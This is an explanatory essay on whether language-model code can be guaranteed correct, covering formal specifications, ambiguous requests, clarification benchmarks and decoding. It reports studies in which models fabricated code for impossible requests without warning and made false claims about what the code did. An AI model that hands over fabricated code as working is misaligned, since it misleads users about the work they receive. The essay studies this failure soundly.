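# Can language models guarantee code that exactly matches a plain-language specification?

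## What would it mean to guarantee that code is exactly correct?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it and repeats the step until the text is complete. Source code is also text, so the same procedure writes programs. A person types a request that describes in ordinary language what the program should do, and gets back code in a language such as Python or Java. Many people now run that code after little or no review, a habit that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named "vibe coding" in 2025.

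Code that a language model writes from a plain-language specification usually looks right, compiles and passes a few tests. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls it "plausible by construction" but not correct by construction. Whether anything could guarantee more than plausibility depends on what the program has to agree with to count as correct.

### From intention to running program

Several steps lie between what a person wants and what a computer does. The person expresses an intention in a request. Someone, or a model, may then turn the request into a formal specification, a statement in logic of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. The code comes next, followed by the running program, which is what a particular processor does after a compiler translates the code into machine instructions. Most people who use coding models skip the formal specification.

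Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, express this chain mathematically, which shows what part of it cannot be tested. They represent the person's intention as the set U of all programs that person would accept. It has to be a set because many programs achieve the same end and because people tolerate harmless extras, such as a script that installs a tool the machine already has. A program p is correct exactly when p belongs to U, but no procedure can test this, since U exists only in the person's mind. A formal specification s also defines a set of programs, Sat(s), and they assume that a machine can decide whether p belongs to Sat(s).

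So the machine can establish that p is in Sat(s), but the person wants p to be in U. If s is a good rendering of the request, Sat(s) should contain all of U and probably more, because requests leave details out. A program that passes the check can therefore still be outside U. Only the user can rule that out, and Councilman and colleagues present this as a property of the problem rather than a weakness of their design. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, a paper on checking industrial code, similarly explains that verification gives assurance that software behaves as specified, but whether it behaves as *intended* depends on how well the specification agrees with the designer's goals.

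The later links are different. Whether code meets a formal specification is a mathematical question, and so is whether the compiled program does what the code prescribes. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, states the second of these as follows. Write S ⇓ B when source program S can run with observable behavior B, where a behavior covers the inputs and outputs and whether the run ends, goes on forever or goes wrong. The compiled program C is faithful to S if

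∀B, C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B

that is, if C never does anything that S could not have done. Leroy proved a property of this kind, restricted to source programs that never go wrong, for a compiler that produces code for a real processor. Below the compiler there is still the hardware. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, had already suggested in 1969 that one could reason about the circuits in the same manner, until confidence was "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

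### Preconditions and postconditions

The usual form of a formal specification also comes from that paper. Hoare wrote P {Q} R to mean that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q completes. P is the precondition and R is the postcondition. A program is functionally correct if it meets its formal specification on every input the precondition allows.

Take the request "remove the duplicates from a list". For an input list a and an output list r, one possible postcondition has two parts:

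- for all positions i < j in r, r[i] ≠ r[j] (the output has no repeats);
- for every value x, x occurs in r if and only if x occurs in a (the output contains exactly the input's values).

Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the output [1, 2, 3, 4] satisfies both conditions. Lahiri raises another possible reading, in which every value that appears more than once is removed entirely. That reading would give [1, 3, 4], which breaks the same-values condition. Both conditions are needed. Without the no-repeats condition, a program could return its input unchanged, and without the same-values condition, it could return an empty list every time.

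This postcondition allows more outputs than it may seem to. BasicLeanDatastructures, a code library with machine-checked theorems about lists, includes a proof that two lists have the same length if they contain the same values without repeats. Its documentation adds that their order may differ. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], every acceptable output therefore has four elements, which can be in any of 24 orders. A Python program that keeps the first copy of each value in place will often give a different output from one that returns the distinct values sorted, but both are functionally correct. "Exactly correct" in this sense means always returning an output that the formal specification allows, whether it allows one or many.

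The French research team Toccata publishes a verified program for this task, with essentially the postcondition above and the precondition that the input array has at least one element. The proof therefore does not cover calls with an empty array. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (Huang, Meyer and Oriol, 2026) describes a convention under which such a call is the fault of the caller, not the program.

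A program that has been proved correct can also fail by never finishing. Hoare illustrates his method with a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets r to x and q to 0, and as long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. With x = 7 and y = 2, it stops at q = 3 and r = 1. Hoare proved, without any precondition, that on completion x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. But if y is 0, subtracting it leaves r unchanged, so the test 0 ≤ r stays true and the loop runs forever. The theorem still holds in this case because it covers only runs that end.

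Computer scientists call this partial correctness, which means that if the program ends, its result is right. A program that loops forever on every list is therefore partially correct for the duplicates specification, and for any other. Total correctness adds that the program is certain to end, and for the division program it requires the precondition y > 0. Manna and Pnueli (1974), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, extended Hoare's method so that one proof shows both that the program ends and that its result is right.

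### Every input, or the inputs tried

Programmers mostly gain confidence in code by testing it on chosen inputs. Huang and colleagues give an example of a bug that testing can miss. A routine meant to find the largest number in an array has a loop that stops one step early, so it never examines the last element. It returns 0 for the array [0, 1], but it gives the right answer whenever the largest value occurs before the end. If an array holds a hundred different numbers in random order, the routine has a one in a hundred chance of being wrong, so someone who tests ten such arrays has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure.

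A program is functionally correct if it meets its specification on every allowed input. One failed test therefore proves it incorrect, but passing tests prove it correct only if they cover every allowed input. That is impossible for a program that accepts any list, because there are infinitely many lists.

A verifier is a program that analyzes the text of code, without running it, to check whether the code meets a formal specification on all inputs. Dafny, a programming language with built-in constructs for specifications, includes a verifier. *Accessible Software Verification with Dafny* (Leino, 2017) explains that this verifier marks whatever it cannot prove, much as a word processor marks possible misspellings, and relies on the programmer for hints.

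A verifier is sound if it never accepts code that violates the formal specification, and complete if it never fails to accept code that satisfies it. Equivalently, in the lecture slides *Program Analysis*, a sound analysis misses no bugs and a complete one raises no false alarms. Either property is trivial to get by itself, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

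A guarantee requires soundness. Incompleteness mostly creates extra work. When the verifier that Huang and colleagues use reports that a postcondition "may be violated", the code or the specification may be wrong, the programmer may have left out a hint, or the proof may be too hard for the tool. Councilman and colleagues measured incompleteness in their own verifier, which checks scripts for configuring computers. On 21 tasks, it confirmed only 83 percent of the correct programs.

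Some tools give up soundness on purpose. Kiniry, Morkan and Denby describe ESC/Java2, a checker for Java programs, as neither sound nor complete. Its purpose is to help programmers find some kinds of errors quickly, and its developers had to balance missed errors and false alarms against running time and development effort. That trade-off is sensible for finding bugs, but approval from such a tool does not prove that a program is correct. They also warn that people often use "sound" and "complete" imprecisely. Lahiri, for instance, applies the terms to specifications, where "sound" means that the specification rejects no valid program.

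Proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), can also be used to prove claims about all inputs. A person or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small part of the software, called the kernel, checks each step, so readers do not have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Both kinds of tool require a formal specification to start from, and building a proof with either takes substantial work.

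### Guarantees about a generator, a program or a rate

People who speak of "guaranteed correct" generated code may have quite different promises in mind. The most ambitious is about the generator: every program it emits is correct. Compilers show that this is possible for some generators of code. Leroy calls a compiler Comp verified if there is a formal proof that

∀S, C, Comp(S) = OK(C) ⟹ S ≈ C

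where S ≈ C means that the output C preserves the meaning of the source S. The compiler may also report an error and emit nothing. A compiler that always reports an error satisfies the definition, as Leroy points out, and is useless. The counterpart for a language model would be a theorem about the model itself, covering every formal specification and every sequence of tokens it might produce.

A weaker guarantee is that one particular program has been shown to meet its formal specification. The next program from the same generator needs its own check. In Leroy's setting, the check is a function Validate, and a proof that Validate(S, C) = true implies S ≈ C removes the need to prove the compiler itself correct.

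Checking each output of a compiler is nearly as good as proving the compiler correct. Leroy shows that an unverified compiler, followed by a verified validator that rejects whatever fails, is itself a verified compiler. The combination emits compiled code C only when the validator returns true, which implies S ≈ C for the source program S, however C was produced. The same reasoning applies if a language model replaces the compiler and a formal specification replaces the source program. A model of any quality, followed by a sound verifier, gives a system that emits only code meeting the formal specification, though it may emit nothing. The unreliability of language models therefore does not by itself settle whether guarantees are possible.

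*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler that uses both arrangements. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, wrote the compiler and its proofs in Lean in 34 days under Rinard's supervision. The agent proved the basic translation steps correct for every well-formed input program. The optimization steps, which make the output faster, have no such proof. Each one produces a certificate with its result, and a proved checker rejects the optimization if the certificate fails the check, leaving the compiler with the slower, correct version. Rinard preferred certificates for these steps because optimizations change often, and a change to one typically requires no new proof. In one case the agent wrote and deployed a new method for assigning processor registers within several minutes. Rinard did not read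 the verified code to check its correctness, because the proofs made that unnecessary.

The remaining kind of guarantee limits the share of programs that are wrong. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2025) describes a system that can answer "I don't know" when its confidence is low. The user picks an error level ε and a failure probability δ. The method then uses a sample of problems to set the confidence threshold for answering, so that with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of delivered programs that are wrong is at most ε. With ε = 0.05, up to one delivered program in twenty may be wrong, and the method doesn't identify which ones. The guarantee also assumes that future requests resemble the sample. It counts a program as wrong only if it fails more than a tolerated fraction of automatically generated tests, so a program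 can count as right without being functionally correct.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) offer a variant in which the system removes the doubtful parts of a program. They bound, again with a chosen confidence, how often the remaining fragment cannot be completed into a correct program.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, argues that neither a proof nor a statistical bound is a weaker form of the other. A proof holds universally over an explicitly stated model, while a statistical bound holds under assumptions about where the data come from. That seems right for code as well. People can estimate how often programs are correct without a formal specification, for instance by asking users whether the program did what they wanted, but a proof requires one. However, a rate allows for some wrong programs, and someone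 about to run a program on their only copy of a customer list needs to know whether that particular program is correct.

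## Does a request in ordinary language pick out one program?

Someone who asks a model to remove the duplicates from a customer list may feel that they have asked for one definite thing. A programmer could carry out the request in at least four ways. The program could keep the first copy of each entry, keep the last copy, keep one copy of each and sort the result, or drop every entry that occurs more than once. With numbers in place of customers, the outputs are:

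| What the program does | [2, 3, 1, 3] | [1, 2, 2, 3] | [5, 2, 1, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps first copies | [2, 3, 1] | [1, 2, 3] | [5, 2, 1, 3] |
| Keeps last copies | [2, 1, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | [5, 1, 2, 3] |
| Keeps one copy and sorts | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3, 5] |
| Drops every repeated value | [2, 1] | [1, 3] | [5, 1, 3] |

Each program gives a different output on [2, 3, 1, 3]. Every program that keeps one copy of each value gives the same output on [1, 2, 2, 3], because that input is already sorted. Someone who tried only that input would have little reason to suspect that the request was ambiguous. The postcondition in the previous section accepts the first three programs and rejects the fourth.

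Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, use the same request as an example and give a definition that fits it. Let 𝕀(R) be the set of plausible interpretations of a request R, and let F_I(x) be the output that interpretation I calls for on input x. The request is ambiguous for code generation if

∃ I, I′ ∈ 𝕀(R), ∃ x, F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x)

Under this definition, a request is ambiguous only if two plausible interpretations give different outputs for at least one input, so loose wording that never affects an output doesn't count. The definition leaves "plausible" to human judgment, and people judge differently. HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems widely used to measure code generation, has a task that asks the programmer to "remove all elements that occur more than once". *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) treats this wording as ambiguous, since [4, 4, 3, 5, 5]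 might become [4, 3, 5] or just [3]. HumanEval's own tests require [3]. *Hints-In-Browser* (2024), a paper on automated feedback for programming students, includes an exercise with nearly the same wording, which asks for a list "with all repeated occurrences of any element removed", but its correct answer keeps the first copy of each element.

### Ambiguity, omission, contradiction and impossibility

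A request is ambiguous when its words have more than one meaning. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Output the square of A + B". If A = 2 and B = 3, squaring the whole sum gives 25, while squaring only A and then adding B gives 7.

An omission leaves out something the program needs. Some omissions are obvious. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of whether coding agents ask for what they need, includes requests cut down to little more than "I have a list of integers", which nobody could act on without asking what to do with the list. Other omissions are invisible because the request still seems complete, even though it describes the wrong program. Yang and colleagues shortened a HumanEval task to "return the product of the digits", when the original task was to multiply only the odd digits. For 3526, the original answer is 15 and the natural answer to the shortened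 request is 180. Yang and colleagues count both readings as plausible, but it is hard to see why someone reading the shortened request would think of odd digits.

A small addition can make a request contradictory, so that no program can meet all its conditions. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) takes a task that asks for the similar elements in two lists and adds that the result should include only elements that are not in both.

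Other requests make sense but cannot be met because of some fact outside the text. The fact may be mathematical. For example, no program can count exactly how many different items have appeared in an endless stream while using a fixed amount of memory. It may also be a fact about the world, as when a request names a software package that nobody ever published. No program satisfies these requests, unlike ambiguous ones, which too many programs satisfy. The right response is to refuse or to point out the problem.

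Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, measured how often models do that. They wrote 270 requests that no program can satisfy. One was for code in which all threads acquire two locks in the same order, although one thread has to start with lock A and another with lock B. They also wrote 91 solvable requests by making small changes to impossible ones, such as replacing an invented package with a real one. They gave both sets to 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and collected 6,137 responses. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, sorted the responses using a note on why each request was impossible. It agreed with human labels on 94 percent of a sample of 138.

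On the impossible requests, 54 percent of responses contained fabricated code and 31 percent were correct refusals. The rest were sound answers that did not refuse, such as code that corrected a misspelled package name. Two-thirds of the fabrications came without any warning, and another 19 percent followed a note that something might be wrong. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so they could refuse much more often before users found them overcautious.

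Larger models did better, but how much better depended on the type of request. The figures are the share of responses with fabricated code:

| Model size (parameters) | Theoretical impossibilities, including contradictions | Nonexistent packages and features |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% |

When requests named invented JavaScript or Rust packages, even the largest group fabricated code on 85 percent of them. A plausible explanation is that a model can work out from general knowledge that two conditions conflict, but has to look up whether a particular name exists. Looking up package names is easy to automate and worth doing, because attackers can register names that models tend to invent. It would not catch every fabrication, because in 43 percent of them the code could compile and run, and only the claims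 about what it did were false.

Dasu and colleagues tested no closed models. They ran the 12 smaller models at reduced numerical precision, which may explain part of the difference they attribute to size. Models also fabricated more often when requests were framed as internal documentation (64 percent) than when they were framed as coming from a learner (43 percent).

### Correct under which reading?

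Suppose a model answers "remove the duplicates" with a program that keeps the first copy of each item. Given [2, 3, 1, 3], the program returns [2, 3, 1], which is right under one reading of the request and wrong under the other three. Studying the program further won't settle whether it is correct, because we already know what it does. A program is correct only relative to a particular reading of the request, so "exactly correct" has no definite meaning until someone chooses one.

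However, some readings allow several outputs, so one program can sometimes satisfy more than one reading. For example, a program that keeps first copies is correct both for someone who wants first copies and for someone who doesn't care about the order. But "keep first copies" and "sort the result" require different outputs for [2, 3, 1, 3], so no program can satisfy both.

More exact wording leaves fewer possible readings of a request, but sometimes still more than one. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from a software security company, describes a request that comes with exact code: translate into Python a C function that adds 1 to an integer. Three leading models all wrote the obvious Python function. In C, the result is undefined if the sum is too large for the integer type, while Python returns the larger number. The essay treats this as a change of meaning.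 The translation is faithful by the standard Leroy used for compilers, which covers only source programs that never go wrong. Both positions are reasonable, because "translate" can mean that the Python program must agree with the C program wherever C defines a result, or that it must preserve whatever the original developer relied on. That might include how a particular compiler handles overflow.

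Carefully written prompts can also omit requirements. *TestJack* (2026) audited DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks for coding agents, whose creators wrote the prompts from scratch and reviewed them. In 29 tasks, the prompt omitted at least one requirement that the reference solution met but most otherwise successful models did not.

People rarely read a request in isolation, and context and convention settle much of what it means. The exercise in *Hints-In-Browser* comes with one example, [5, 2, 1, 2, 3] → [5, 2, 1, 3], which excludes the other three programs, as the first table shows. Existing code, file names and the habits of a trade also narrow the possible meanings. Models benefit from this context too. Fang and colleagues deleted necessary details from 419 programming problems and let models ask about them. GPT-5 asked less than one question per problem on average and still solved 41.1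 percent, compared with 52.5 percent when it had the full text. Some of that success may come from memory, since the original problems are public.

But convention can also lead a model to contradict the request. *CoMem* (2026) describes several systems that revise code after a failed attempt, working on a task that required removing every value that occurred more than once. One system restated this requirement correctly in a note to itself, but then followed the common practice of keeping one copy and wrote a program that kept the first copy of each repeated value.

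Models also fill the same gap differently from one attempt to the next. Yang and colleagues generated five programs for each request and counted how many pairs of programs differed in their test results. On their HumanEval problems, the share of pairs that differed rose from 14 to 28 percent for GPT-4 when the request was ambiguous, and from 7 to 17 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Both are older models, and newer ones may be more consistent. But even a model that always chose the same reading would still be guessing. Context can make one reading very likely, which is often all a person needs, but a guarantee about the program requires someone to have decided which reading is meant.

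### Asking the user

A system that notices a gap in a request can ask about it. For the duplicates request, the single question "What should the result be for [2, 3, 1, 3]?" would be enough to choose among the four programs. It would not settle ambiguities that neither side has thought of, such as whether "Anna" and "anna" are duplicates. Still, the system would no longer have to guess at a decision that only the user is entitled to make. Getting models to ask at the right moment is difficult, and several experiments from 2025 and 2026 have measured how well they do it.

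In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, each of the 419 problems lacked one to three details, with an average of 1.65. The model had up to six rounds, and in each it could either ask one question or write the code. If its question matched a missing detail, it got the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 questions per problem and GPT-5 asked 0.70. When a problem lacked two details, the best model asked about both only 8 percent of the time. Letting models reason at length before they answered improved their code on complete problems but hardly improved their questions. Models were good at noticing a missing unit or number of decimal places but poor at noticing a missing tie-breaking rule, which matters more for programs like those in the duplicates example.

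Some of the failures that Fang and colleagues attribute to ambiguity look like plain mistakes. In one case, they deleted an example from a problem that asked for the shortest palindrome beginning with a given string. The model wrote a program that returns a longer palindrome, although the request still included the word "shortest".

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made asking questions much more necessary. They put three to five obstacles (missing, ambiguous or contradictory information) into each of 300 software and database tasks, and kept only tasks that models almost never solved without help. An agent could question a simulated human, who answered only questions about the obstacles. Given all the information at the start, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 percent of the database tasks in at least one of three tries. When it had to decide what to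 ask, it solved 39 percent. On the software tasks it fell from 69 to 9 percent. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on the database tasks, falling from 86 to 5 percent, and it uncovered only 14 percent of the obstacles there.

Those results date from April 2026, and models have improved since. The benchmark's leaderboard at Scale Labs lists scores of 79.67 for Muse Wonder 1.0 and 65.32 for GPT-6 Astra, both above every score in the original paper for tasks where the agent had to ask. Training also helps. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) reports that a model trained on examples of clarification asked good questions 52 percent of the time, more than twice as often as the models without that training. *CONTRA* (2026) instead uses a procedure that looks widely for possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. On the problems by Fang and colleagues,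 it found more of the missing details than the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands did with the same model.

Models solve more problems when they get answers to their questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from 500 reports of real software problems and gave the full reports to a simulated user. Requiring models to interact with this user raised their success rates by up to 74 percent over working from the shortened reports alone. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with full reports. The models did not interact with the user unless instructed to. In everyday use, some agents now ask questions unprompted. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's usage data show that on complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than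 people interrupt it.

Questions help least when nothing in the request hints that something is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 48 tasks with the goal, the context or the restrictions left ambiguous or missing, in 20,160 runs across five models and four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its input and carries out its actions). Agents succeeded in 76.5 percent of runs with full information and 12.5 percent with the goal missing. With the restrictions missing, they finished the work in 77.5 percent of runs but succeeded in none, because each time they finished, they had broken a rule they hadn't been told about.

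The result shows that asking can do little to uncover unstated rules. The agents received no replies to their questions, so Huang, Li and colleagues estimated the value of asking by replacing each run that contained a question with the average result under full information. By this estimate, success rose to 36.6 percent when a goal was missing but to only 3.2 percent when restrictions were missing, because agents seldom asked about rules they had no reason to suspect. If the person who wants the duplicates removed forgets to say that the original file must be kept, the agent will probably not ask about it.

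### Dijkstra's objection

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that programming in ordinary language was a mistake. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), he argued that communication is itself work, and that changing how two parties communicate can add to the work on both sides. He was answering people who found formal notation a burden and hoped that machines would one day accept instructions in English or Dutch. They assumed that if the machine did more of the work, people would have less to do.

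Dijkstra's main argument was that a formal text, by obeying only a few simple rules, excludes many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He wrote that what people call the naturalness of their native tongue comes down to how easily they can use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". As evidence, he argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that progress came when Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole designed formal symbols. Schoolchildren can now use those symbols to do what once took genius. Dijkstra guessed that if computers had accepted only ordinary language from the beginning, computer science would have consisted mainly of finding a way from that language to a well-defined formal system.

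Dijkstra also suspected that machines of this kind would be as hard to build as to use. He was too pessimistic about their use, since people with no training in programming now get working programs from them. His point that ordinary language can hide nonsense has held up much better. The request to take two locks in a consistent order and in opposite orders is grammatical English and sounds like routine work. Writing its two conditions as a formal specification would reveal that no program can be proved to meet both.

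One answer to Dijkstra is that people often don't have an exact intention to write down. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on programming with language models, observes that developers who write code by hand form a specification in their heads as they write. Someone may not realize that they care about the order of a list until they see it in the wrong order. Writing a complete formal text at the start would require decisions they can't make yet. A conversation with a model that produces something to look at may be a better way to reach those decisions.

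Trinh and colleagues have evidence that some gaps become visible only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61 percent of the obstacles when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the task description and could ask questions. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tested longer exchanges, in which a simulated user begins with incomplete instructions, looks at the agent's work, and reveals further requirements. The strongest models solved about half as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, though they often recovered most of what the user wanted. The simulated user's goal was fixed, so real users who change their minds after seeing a result are probably harder to satisfy.

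If intentions do form this way, a formal specification written on the first day may describe something the person no longer wants by the end of the week, and any proof that relied on it would have to be redone. But writing the specification also helps people form their intentions. To state "remove the duplicates" in logic, they have to decide whether the order of the result matters, which they can easily put off while they stick to English.

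## Why does writing code token by token carry no guarantee?

Even when the person has made all of those decisions and the request has only one sensible reading, the model can still write a program that does something else. For example, it might write "less than" in a loop that needs "less than or equal".

### From scores to code

At each step, a language model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. This number is the token's score, or logit. Software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula known as softmax:

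P(i) = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature, a setting that the person running the model can often choose. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. When we compare two tokens the sum cancels, so the odds between them depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(i) / P(j) = exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / τ)

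Suppose the model is writing a loop that visits every item in a list, and has written `while i` so far. The next token will probably be `<` or `<=`. Positions in a Python list start at 0, so if n is the number of items, the last one is at position n − 1 and the loop needs `i < n`. If n is the position of the last item, the loop needs `i <= n`, and writing `<` would skip that item, the same bug as in the routine that never examined the end of its array.

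If `<` scores 4.6 higher than `<=`, the odds of picking `<` over `<=` at temperature 1 are e^4.6, or about 99 to 1. Halving the temperature doubles the exponent to 9.2, which raises the odds to about 9,900 to 1. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

The correct token depends on what n stands for, and the meaning of n can affect the model's choice only through the scores. If the scores favor `<` in a program that needs `<=`, the model writes the wrong token about 99 times in 100 at temperature 1, and every time at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose its top-ranked token more often, which helps only when that token is correct.

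Softmax gives every token some probability, so developers often discard the least likely ones before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Inference Algorithms* (Fried, 2025), a set of lecture slides on code generation, illustrates both with the sentence "The capital of Pennsylvania is". The model gave 34.3 percent to Harrisburg, the correct answer, 31.1 percent to Philadelphia, 12.9 percent to Pittsburgh and 2.2 percent to Easton. With p = 0.8, top-p removes the less likely answers but keeps these four cities, three of which are wrong. After rescaling, Harrisburg has a probability of about 43 percent. In the loop example, top-p with p = 0.95 would leave only `<`, whether or not it is correct.

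The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the request and everything written so far:

P(t₁ … t_T | request) = ∏ P(tᵢ | request, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Another of Fried's examples shows that a program's probability has little to do with whether it works. The task was to write the body of a function that counts the words in a file. DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, a fairly small and old model, gave a probability of about 0.9 percent to the word `pass`, which in Python means "do nothing". The most probable working version on the slide had a probability of about 1 in 75 million. Longer programs tend to be less probable because each additional token multiplies the product by a number below 1. Real code also contains many functions that programmers left as `pass` to finish later. Two of the working versions on the slide differ only in the name of a variable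 and do the same thing, but one is almost three times as probable as the other.

The most ambitious guarantee in the first section is that every program a generator emits is correct. Sampling without truncation can't meet it, however good the model is, because every token has a positive probability at every step, and so does every finite text, including every incorrect program. Greedy decoding and truncation shrink the set of possible outputs, so they don't rule out a guarantee in the same way. But they drop tokens for being improbable, and the correct program may need one of those tokens.

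### Repeatable is not the same as correct

The same request often produces different code on different runs, even at temperature zero, where no random choice remains. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that researchers asked the model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

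The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Other people's traffic can therefore change the last digits of a score. Fixing the random seed, the number from which software derives its random choices, doesn't remove this variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls only the sampling. When researchers at Thinking Machines Lab used software that always adds in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. The software was slower, and in a separate test it took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took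 26.

Such small disturbances matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same texts individually and in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps, and in each of those the gap between the two highest scores was below 0.05. A gap of 4.6 would have been too large for the top token to change. But one changed token can alter everything after it, and near-ties can occur at many points in a long program. In a test reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model's output changed from token 58 onward when eight copies of the prompt ran together, but not when 32 or 128 did.

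Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried training models to have wider gaps between the top token and the next. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share of answers that changed with the batch fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Repeatability can improve while accuracy drops because it depends on how far the top token is ahead, not on whether that token is right.

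Repeatability lets developers reproduce a failure and compare two models fairly. But whether a program meets a formal specification depends on its text, not on whether the model would write the same text again. For example, a model could produce the same program on every run, with `<` where the program needs `<=`.

### Do small errors add up?

There is a well-known argument that language models must fail at long outputs, usually credited to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Suppose each token has a probability e of being an error. If a program has T tokens, the probability that all of them are right is

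(1 − e)^T

With e = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the probability is 37 percent. With e = 0.0001, it rises to 90 percent, but it falls back to 37 percent for a program ten times as long. For any fixed e above zero, the probability approaches zero as programs get longer.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the formula's algebra but questions its assumptions that every token has the same chance of error, that errors are independent, and that no later token can repair an error.

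The assumption that errors can't be repaired looks doubtful for code. Suppose the model has set i to 0 and written `while i <= n`, where n is the number of items, so the loop runs once too often. The model could still start the loop body with a line that exits when i equals n, which would make the finished program clumsy but correct. Most tokens in a program are right or wrong only in combination with others, some of which come later. Coding agents can also run the program, see it crash and edit the line. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a more general version of the compounding argument, but it assumes that extending two texts never brings them closer together, which rules out repairs.

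Miranda's alternative is a process with two states, on track and off track, in which a program that goes off track can recover. If e is the chance of going off track at each step and r is the chance of recovering, the probability of being on track settles at r / (e + r) instead of falling to zero. With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, a 1,000-token program ends on track 91 percent of the time, and a much longer one does so about as often. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to the results of real systems that use a verifier, but reports no measurements.

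Others have measured how accuracy changes with length, and their results don't fit the assumption of independent errors well. This is unsurprising, since a model reads its own earlier output at every step, as *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out. Accuracy doesn't always hold up better than independence would predict. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had leading models of that year repeat a simple operation many times without tools, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. On all 19 curves they fitted, the share of perfect answers fell faster with length than the exponential decline that independent errors would produce. Answers were nearly perfect up to some length, between 7 and 344 operations depending on the model and task, and then accuracy collapsed.

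In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found one reason why errors might pile up. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the next answers were. This happened in larger models too, but not in models that reason at length before they answer. With reasoning, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go, whereas DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning could not complete four.

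The evidence on whole tasks is harder to interpret. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, looked at data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, on how often agents complete tasks that take people different amounts of time. The data fitted a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time, which is the compounding formula with minutes in place of tokens. Ord later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success rate against task length cannot show whether it does. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and an average over easy and hard tasks can look like a falling risk even if the risk within each task is constant or rising. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. Zhao's analysis of them, which relies on assumptions that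 the data cannot confirm, counts against a falling risk for five leading models in an older METR dataset. In a newer dataset, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

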